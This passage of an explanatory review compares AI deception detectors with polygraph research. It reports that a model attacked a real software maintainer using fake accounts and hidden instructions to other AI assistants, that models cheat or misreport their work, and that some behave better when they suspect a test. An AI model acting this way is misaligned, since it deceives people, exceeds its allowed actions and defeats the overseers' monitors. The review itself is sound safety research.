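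A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 at spotting its own lies without any special training. This may overstate its ability, because GPT-5 had labeled the lies using the same conversations plus extra information. Some of the agreement could come from the two language models classifying lies in similar ways.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues investigated what probes learn to detect instead of lying. They had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They tested eight earlier probes, and on Llama most of them separated the characters' false answers from true ones well, with an index between 0.86 and 0.94. But the models gave all the false answers when told to play a character and all the true ones when told to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed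 by recognising the instruction.

The researchers then placed both answers after the same instruction to play a character. The Did-You-Lie probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33, and the score of one of Goldowsky-Dill's probes fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

Another of their tests separated giving a correct answer from following instructions. The model had to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The researchers supplied a correct answer in round brackets, which broke the rule, and a wrong answer in square brackets, which followed it. Nearly all the probes scored far below 0.5, so they rated the correct answer that broke the rule as more deceptive.

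This could explain why probes rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies in the setting about dangerous knowledge. A model that denies knowing how to do something dangerous is acting much as its developers trained it to, while one that admits to having this knowledge is breaking the rules. A probe that responds to disobedience would treat the honest admission as the lie.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples in which the obedient answer was false. It scored 0.98 on Llama in both versions of the test with characters, and made no errors in the test of obedience. But they designed its training around the flaws they already knew about, and they expect that others remain. On a newer Google model, the Did-You-Lie probe was almost perfect in the test of obedience and two similar tests, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

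### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues examined whether detectors that work on models told to lie also work on models trained to lie. They first tested four detectors on prompted lies in 31 open-weight models, which ranged from 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to about a trillion. All four tended to do better on more capable models, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

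That is encouraging, since the most capable models matter most. Some of the judge's improvement, though, may come from having more text to read. Its balanced accuracy was 0.98 on several of the strongest models but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering.

The researchers then trained new versions of the detectors for each of their 13 model organisms. The table gives median results for the three detectors that do not read the chain of thought.

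| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Accuracy index, prompted lies | Accuracy index, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Goldowsky-Dill's probe was almost useless on the models made to lie when the researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. Its index of 0.75 shows that it could still rank lies above honest answers fairly often. An investigator could recover some of the lost accuracy with a better threshold, but would need known lies from the same model to find it.

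The organisms' lies might be hard to detect because of the training, or because this kind of lie is hard to detect even when a model tells it on instruction. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. Goldowsky-Dill's probe and the unrelated questions again did no better than chance, so they fail on this kind of lie with or without training. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline on the organisms. This comparison covered only one hidden behaviour in one model.

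The judge that read the chain of thought did much better on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had discarded any example in which the chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so the result partly reflects how they chose the examples.

The organisms may also be easier to catch than a model that came to lie by itself. They learned from answers that a model gave under instruction, so they probably still resemble models prompted to lie. They also weren't trained to evade the detectors. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has this goal". They think detectors could still help investigators who combine them with other evidence.

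### A competition won by checking facts

Cadenza Labs' July 2026 competition, *Aletheia's Quest*, showed how a detector can score well without discovering what a model believes. Teams built detectors for models that the organisers had induced to lie in various ways. Some entries could use only conversations with the suspect model and a small judge model, while others could also read the suspect's internal activity. EleutherAI, an AI research group, competed against 18 other teams and published an account of its methods.

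EleutherAI's judge mostly checked facts. It answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrote the reply as a list of plain claims and decided whether it was deceptive. Its accuracy index averaged 0.926 on the two validation datasets, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised this only to 0.945. On the last day, the team SAIN overtook EleutherAI with scores of about 0.95 and 0.97. The organisers had reserved hidden data for the final ranking.

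One of the two sets was too easy to show much. A simple judge supplied by the organisers scored 0.96 on it and about 0.56 on the other.

EleutherAI also ran an experiment to find out how judges do so well. It selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that the model got wrong every time. It paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The claim not to know was false for the first group and true for the second, but the reply itself contained no clue to whether it was true.

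Three judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether a small judge could answer the question on its own worked better, with an index of about 0.82. Language models learn from much of the same text, so the questions one model can answer are often ones another can answer too. This helps with trivia, but it would not reveal a goal that only the tested model has, and it may work poorly when that model can answer far more questions than the judge can.

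Probes had the same problem in the competition as elsewhere. EleutherAI later tried five of its probes on a large collection of deception tests. Each probe worked very well on some tests, but on at least one it tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than lies.

The competition counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it was false, whether or not the model meant to mislead anyone. EleutherAI criticised this definition, which Liars' Bench also uses. In one of its examples, a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the sake of the exercise, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The last statement counts as a lie, although no reader would be fooled. The definition also misses a model that misleads people by leaving things out of a report on a long task.

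### How to know whether a model is lying

All of these accuracy figures depend on researchers knowing which statements were lies. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Anyone can check that this is false, but the model may be mistaken. To call it a lie, researchers have to show that the model believed the capital was Canberra.

Researchers can't rely on asking a model what it believes when it may be lying, because it may lie about that as well. So they ask at another time, when it has no reason to lie, and assume that its belief was the same both times. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses data from Liars' Bench, in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right.

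The assumption may be false, because what a language model appears to believe depends heavily on the context. To check it, researchers would need evidence of what the model believed when it made the statement, but a method that provides this evidence is already a lie detector.

Cooney and colleagues, following Smith and colleagues, call this a form of circularity. Researchers can label a lie with confidence only if some method has already exposed the belief behind it. A test made up of such lies can't show how well a detector would work on lies that no existing method exposes.

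Even ordinary labelling is unreliable. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their first set of labels, about a quarter changed. In one Liars' Bench setting, a model counts as lying if it gives a wrong answer to a question with a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the answer key for this setting, and it disagreed with the key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Some of the answers labelled as lies may therefore have been correct.

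Smith and colleagues identify three ways an apparent lie may not be strategic deception. One is that it may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, and a dog may whine at the door only because whining has got it into the garden before. If a model has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may be reacting to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can test for this by changing the situation. A dog that goes on whining after its owner has become sceptical is probably acting out of habit, and the same may be true of a model whose answers stay the same whatever its listener believes.

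The model may also be playing a part, and an actor who says something false on stage is not trying to deceive the audience. In one test from a collection called MASK, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the US president asks it about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if it were writing a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, so it may also have suspected a test.

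Finally, the instructions may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and then found it very difficult to get the model to admit that it wasn't. An instruction to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which suggests that Gemini was not just following instructions. If it believed that it was Qwen, then saying so was a mistake, not a lie. In the MASK tests, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

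These questions are harder to settle for language models than for animals. Biologists can assume that an animal wants food and safety, and can infer what it believes from its actions. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything, and in a conversation it only produces text. If it contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement it believes.

### Proposed remedies

Researchers could ignore intent and look only for statements that a model believes are false, as Liars' Bench does. Such statements are much easier to produce, and a detector for them would catch many strategic lies. But researchers would still face the main difficulty of establishing what the model believed, and they would also have to decide whether fiction counts as false.

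The chain of thought can provide clearer labels. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, its answer is usually easy to label. But this method would label a model honest if it deceived without writing down its intent. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by picking up written plans to deceive, yet miss every case where the model wrote no plan. Smith and colleagues accept the method for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without reasoning in writing, but expect it to become less reliable as models improve.

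Researchers can also give a model a known belief by training it on invented documents that treat something false as true, then test whether it lies about that belief. The training does not always work, especially for implausible beliefs, so they still have to check what the model believes.

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open-weight model organisms that other researchers had built, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many of them were based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about its own behaviour are unreliable. The ordinary version, which nobody had trained to hide anything, falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two ordinary Qwen models did so on no more than 2.5%.

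Researchers have better evidence that a model is lying when the belief it hides affects what it does as well as what it says. If an organism uses feminine French grammar for the user while denying that it knows the user's gender, the grammar is evidence that the denial is false. Cooney and colleagues tested their organisms on new tasks where the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. Organisms based on the older Qwen model acted on the hidden belief in 60% of cases, and those based on the newer one did so in 78%. The organism that fails maths questions reasoned about doing so in 94% of new problems. These results make it less likely that the false answers are a mere reflex, but the method only works for beliefs that show up in behaviour.

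Some researchers hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they point out that nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception. A developer would want good evidence before taking a costly step such as withdrawing a model because a detector flagged it.

Cooney and colleagues recommend contests in which one team builds lying models and another tries to catch them. The first team could train its models to evade the detectors, which none of the institute's organisms had to do. That would be a harder test, but the team would still have to prove that its models were lying. It would also have far less computing power than the companies that train the most capable models, so a detector that caught the team's models might still fail on one of the companies' models.

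## Where the polygraph comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Smith and colleagues come close to comparing AI deception detectors with polygraphs. They attribute whatever success interrogation has to the stress people tend to feel when they lie, which an interrogator can measure or exploit. A detector for language models would likewise need something that happens inside a model whenever it lies. Otherwise there is no reason to expect it to recognise lies that differ from those used to develop it.

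Such a common sign may not exist. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent may notice the habit, but the program may have no internal representation of discovered attacks, because its search for good moves can produce each one separately. They don't think language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a single internal cause.

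They mention interrogation only in passing and draw most of their comparisons with animals. The detailed comparison with mock crimes below extends their remark and is not their own argument.

| | People taking polygraph tests | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the lie | Experimenters tell volunteers to lie, but real thieves decide for themselves | Researchers usually prompt or train the model to lie |
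| Stakes | A small bonus in experiments, a career or liberty in real cases | Threats in a prompt, which may mean nothing to the model |
| Awareness | Everyone knows it is a test, and volunteers know it is research | Models often suspect a test |
| Adaptation | Some suspects prepare, and some experimenters coach volunteers | Cooney and colleagues' 13 lying models had no training in evasion |
| Confirmation in real use | Mostly confessions, which a failed test can prompt | Investigations, which a detector's alarm can prompt |

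### Instructions and motives

A model told to lie is in much the same position as a volunteer told to steal, but its lie may be even less real. The volunteer has at least taken a $20 note and remembers doing so, whereas a model playing a secret service agent has no documents to guard.

Smith and colleagues found an odd example in an early version of a Liars' Bench setting. The user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to announce it. The wrong letter may have been a compromise between refusing to help and following the format instruction.

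Tests that give a model a reason to lie, without telling it to, are closer to the Israeli experiment in which policemen had a chance to cheat. But unlike in a mock crime, researchers can't decide at random who lies. In Hopkins and colleagues' settings, Qwen3-235B lied about 20% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B about 42%. Every model lied in more than 76% of cases when the setting encouraged it to hide an ability, but in fewer than about 32% when encouraged to agree with the user. Because the lies come disproportionately from certain situations, a detector may learn to recognise the situation rather than the lying.

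A mock thief knows whether they took the envelope, but a model may also be unable to report its reasons truthfully. In one of these settings, the researchers showed models examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star next to a wrong one. Models often chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues counted this as a lie, but they acknowledge that the model may have no access to the real cause of its choice.

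### Stakes without known fears

The dispute over stakes in polygraph research is largely about fear, which might expose liars or make innocent people look guilty. Critics of the comparison question test worry mainly that truthful suspects react strongly because a false accusation could ruin them. Nobody knows whether a language model has anything comparable to fear. If it doesn't, this worry doesn't apply to AI, though honest models can still trigger false alarms for other reasons, such as breaking a rule about how to answer.

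Researchers can write a threat into a prompt, as Hopkins and colleagues did when they told a chess-playing model that it might be shut down. But the model may not believe it. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet the MASK scenarios in real use. The larger and newer models found most of them unconvincing. All the models except Gemma judged most groups of scenarios much less plausible than prompts written by real software developers. The question may have made the models more suspicious, so their answers don't show what they would have assumed if nobody had asked.

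### Models that suspect a test

Real suspects and volunteers both know they are taking a polygraph test, but volunteers also know it is part of an experiment. With AI, suspicion of any kind of test is a bigger problem, because one of the main fears is that a model will behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Cooney and colleagues work, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. At that rate, a 500-case test would include only about 20 cases in which the model did not raise the possibility. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill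 and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises the company for saying almost nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

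In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), gave models an opportunity to cheat on a task and began the prompt in some runs with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The sentence reduced cheating from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The results come from one task and the post describes them as very tentative, but they suggest that test awareness can matter much more for one model than for the version before it.

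A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort tests of deception detectors in two ways. If suspicion makes the model behave honestly, researchers will collect fewer lies, mostly from cases where the model noticed nothing unusual. If the model instead treats the test as fiction and plays along, researchers will collect many false statements that it never expected anyone to believe.

Some probes in von Klinski and colleagues' tests seemed to have learned to recognise role-play. Such a detector could also miss lies in real use, where there is no role-play. Mock crimes largely avoid this problem because guilty and innocent volunteers take the same test and all know it is research.

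### Learning to beat the detector

Cooney and colleagues' models are like volunteers whom nobody has coached to beat the polygraph, yet most of the detectors already struggled with them.

To beat a polygraph, a person has to find out how it works and then practise. A model could learn to evade a detector even if nobody wanted it to, because developers may use the detector's verdicts to decide which answers to reward in training. The research organisation FAR.AI found in *Avoiding AI Deception* that training with a lie detector made models more honest in some conditions and more evasive in others. A detector's accuracy before such training is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy afterwards.

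### An incident outside the deception tests

In July 2026, models deceived real people during a cybersecurity test, not a test of deception. UK AISI had given several models a challenge with live internet access and some safety filters turned off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to Claude Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs.

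The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

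The fake accounts look like the strategic deception that Smith and colleagues want examples of. They were a way to give someone a false belief for a purpose, and Mythos 5 took real actions instead of just making a false statement. But it called the people it targeted "personas" and wrote that they were simulated. If it believed this, it may not have thought it was deceiving anyone real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by replaying the incident in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the challenge, and let the model continue from there. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

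With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 added facts. With a section also added telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant could have had the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They think Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning to complete its task, but their evidence comes largely from what the model wrote,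 and they can't verify that this reflects how it reached its decisions.

Motivated reasoning is a problem for lie detectors because a model that has convinced itself of something false may not be lying when it states it. Motivated reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify it.

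### What the incident can validate

The incident provides unusually good evidence of what the model did. The maintainer was real, and the fake accounts and malicious code are on record. Investigators discovered the incident through network traffic, so the evidence did not depend on a deception detector. Similarly, evidence other than the polygraph exposed Aldrich Ames, who had passed his polygraph tests.

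A developer could use the worst transcript to check whether a detector flags deceptive conduct towards a real person. A failure to flag it would be worth investigating. But if the detector is meant to flag only false statements that a model doesn't believe, it remains unclear whether it should flag Mythos 5's claim that the maintainer was simulated.

Nine runs are also too few to estimate a detection rate. A detector that catches 72% of such runs would catch all nine about one time in twenty, even if the runs were independent. These runs were not independent, because they involved the same model and the same challenge. Some may be no use for testing a lie detector, since taking unauthorised action doesn't always involve lying. The incident can't show how often a detector would raise false alarms in ordinary conversations.

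It was also still a test, though not of deception. Cybersecurity challenges often contain simulated people and websites, so Mythos 5 had some evidence that its targets might not be real. A model doing office work for a customer would seldom have such evidence.

### Deception that nobody finds

The July incident was discovered because it caused unusual network traffic. A model that quietly misled a user might leave no such sign. If a company investigates only the conversations its detector flags, it will confirm some of the lies the detector caught and learn little about those it missed. The same bias arises when police obtain confessions mainly from suspects who fail a polygraph.

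AI companies can keep and search complete records, which gives them an advantage over police. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the value and limits of such a search. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January.

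The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Police could not search past interviews nearly as thoroughly. But reviewing more transcripts would not reveal a kind of misconduct that Claude consistently overlooked.

These four cases are also weaker examples of deception than the July incident, because Anthropic's models had better reason than Mythos 5 to think their targets were not real. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

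Checking a random sample of transcripts would avoid relying on a detector to choose the cases, but it would be practical only for common lies. If serious deception were as rare as these four incidents were among the 481 million transcripts, a random sample of a million would have less than a 1% chance of containing a single case. Running a detector on every transcript creates the same difficulty as screening thousands of employees for a few spies. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 92,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed, even if none contained deception.

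### What researchers can do with a model but not a person

Järviniemi and colleagues ran an experiment that would be impossible with a human suspect. They could return to the moment before the attack, change what the model knew, and see what it did next. They could also question the model in a separate run, so their questions did not affect the run that continued the task. A polygraph examiner who asks a suspect about a crime may change how the suspect reacts to every later question.

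Repeated runs of one model show how reliably it behaves, but they don't provide a varied sample of liars. Testing a model a thousand times is more like interviewing one suspect a thousand times than interviewing a thousand suspects. If a detector misses a certain lie by that model, it may miss the same lie in every copy people use.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity in far more detail than a polygraph examiner can examine a person's thoughts. But they still need examples of known lies to learn which activity goes with lying.

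A model's output can sometimes be used to check whether its statements are true. While studying Fable 5.2, peralice found that the numbers the model claimed to have used in its solutions differed slightly from those in its code. An automated grader had marked these runs as cheating, but the model's explanations sounded so honest that the grader at first seemed to be wrong. The code showed that the claims were false, but not whether the model knew they were. A polygraph examiner seldom has evidence this clear to check a suspect's answer against.

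Models also change much faster than people. A polygraph experiment from the 1970s is still relevant partly because human bodies react in the same ways today. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Results from one model may therefore reveal little about the next version, but researchers can repeat the tests on each new model.

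Even then, the results can be hard to interpret. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included a mention that it might be in an alignment evaluation, while the newer Anthropic models' runs did so much more often. The newer models may have behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its output included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so its behaviour might have been different on the real internet.

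### Two readings of constructed deceivers

One view is that artificial liars provide useful evidence, which improves as tests become more realistic. The polygraph record gives this view some support, because average accuracy was fairly similar in laboratory and field studies, both in the National Research Council's review and in Honts and colleagues' meta-analysis. If mock crimes revealed nothing about real cases, such similar averages would be surprising, unless bias in the field studies happened to hide the difference.

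The July incident is also evidence that constructed tests can reproduce real behaviour, because Mythos 5 attacked simulated people much as it had attacked real ones. But researchers can't infer from this whether a detector that works in the simulation would also work outside it.

The polygraph evidence is weaker on whether greater realism helps. Kircher and colleagues found a link between incentives and accuracy, but it did not appear in the National Research Council's larger set of studies. Nobody can check which experiments came closest to the polygraph's accuracy on real suspects, because every measurement of field accuracy may be seriously biased.

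The opposing view is that a model told or trained to lie is a different kind of liar from one that deceives for its own ends. Cooney and colleagues' results fit this view, since detectors that worked on prompted lies did much worse on trained ones. If detection depends that much on how researchers produce the lie, a model that began to lie without being prompted or trained to could be even harder to catch.

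Polygraphs have similar average accuracy in mock-crime experiments and field studies, which counts against the claim that the experiments are worthless. But the test could still be noticeably less accurate on real suspects than on volunteers.

Models made to lie for a test can still expose a detector's weaknesses, just as coached volunteers showed that people can beat the polygraph. But a detector designed to find an intention to deceive has not necessarily failed if it does not flag false statements in a role-play. Missing a lie is a more serious failure when the model's actions show that it believes what it denies.

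Polygraphs' similar average accuracy in experiments and field studies is not a good reason to expect the same of AI detectors. Volunteers and suspects have the same kind of nervous system, whereas training a model to deceive can change the internal activity that a probe reads. Polygraph researchers also have dozens of field studies, however flawed, to compare with their experiments. The incidents at UK AISI and Anthropic are individual cases and don't provide a field accuracy figure to compare with the results of constructed tests.
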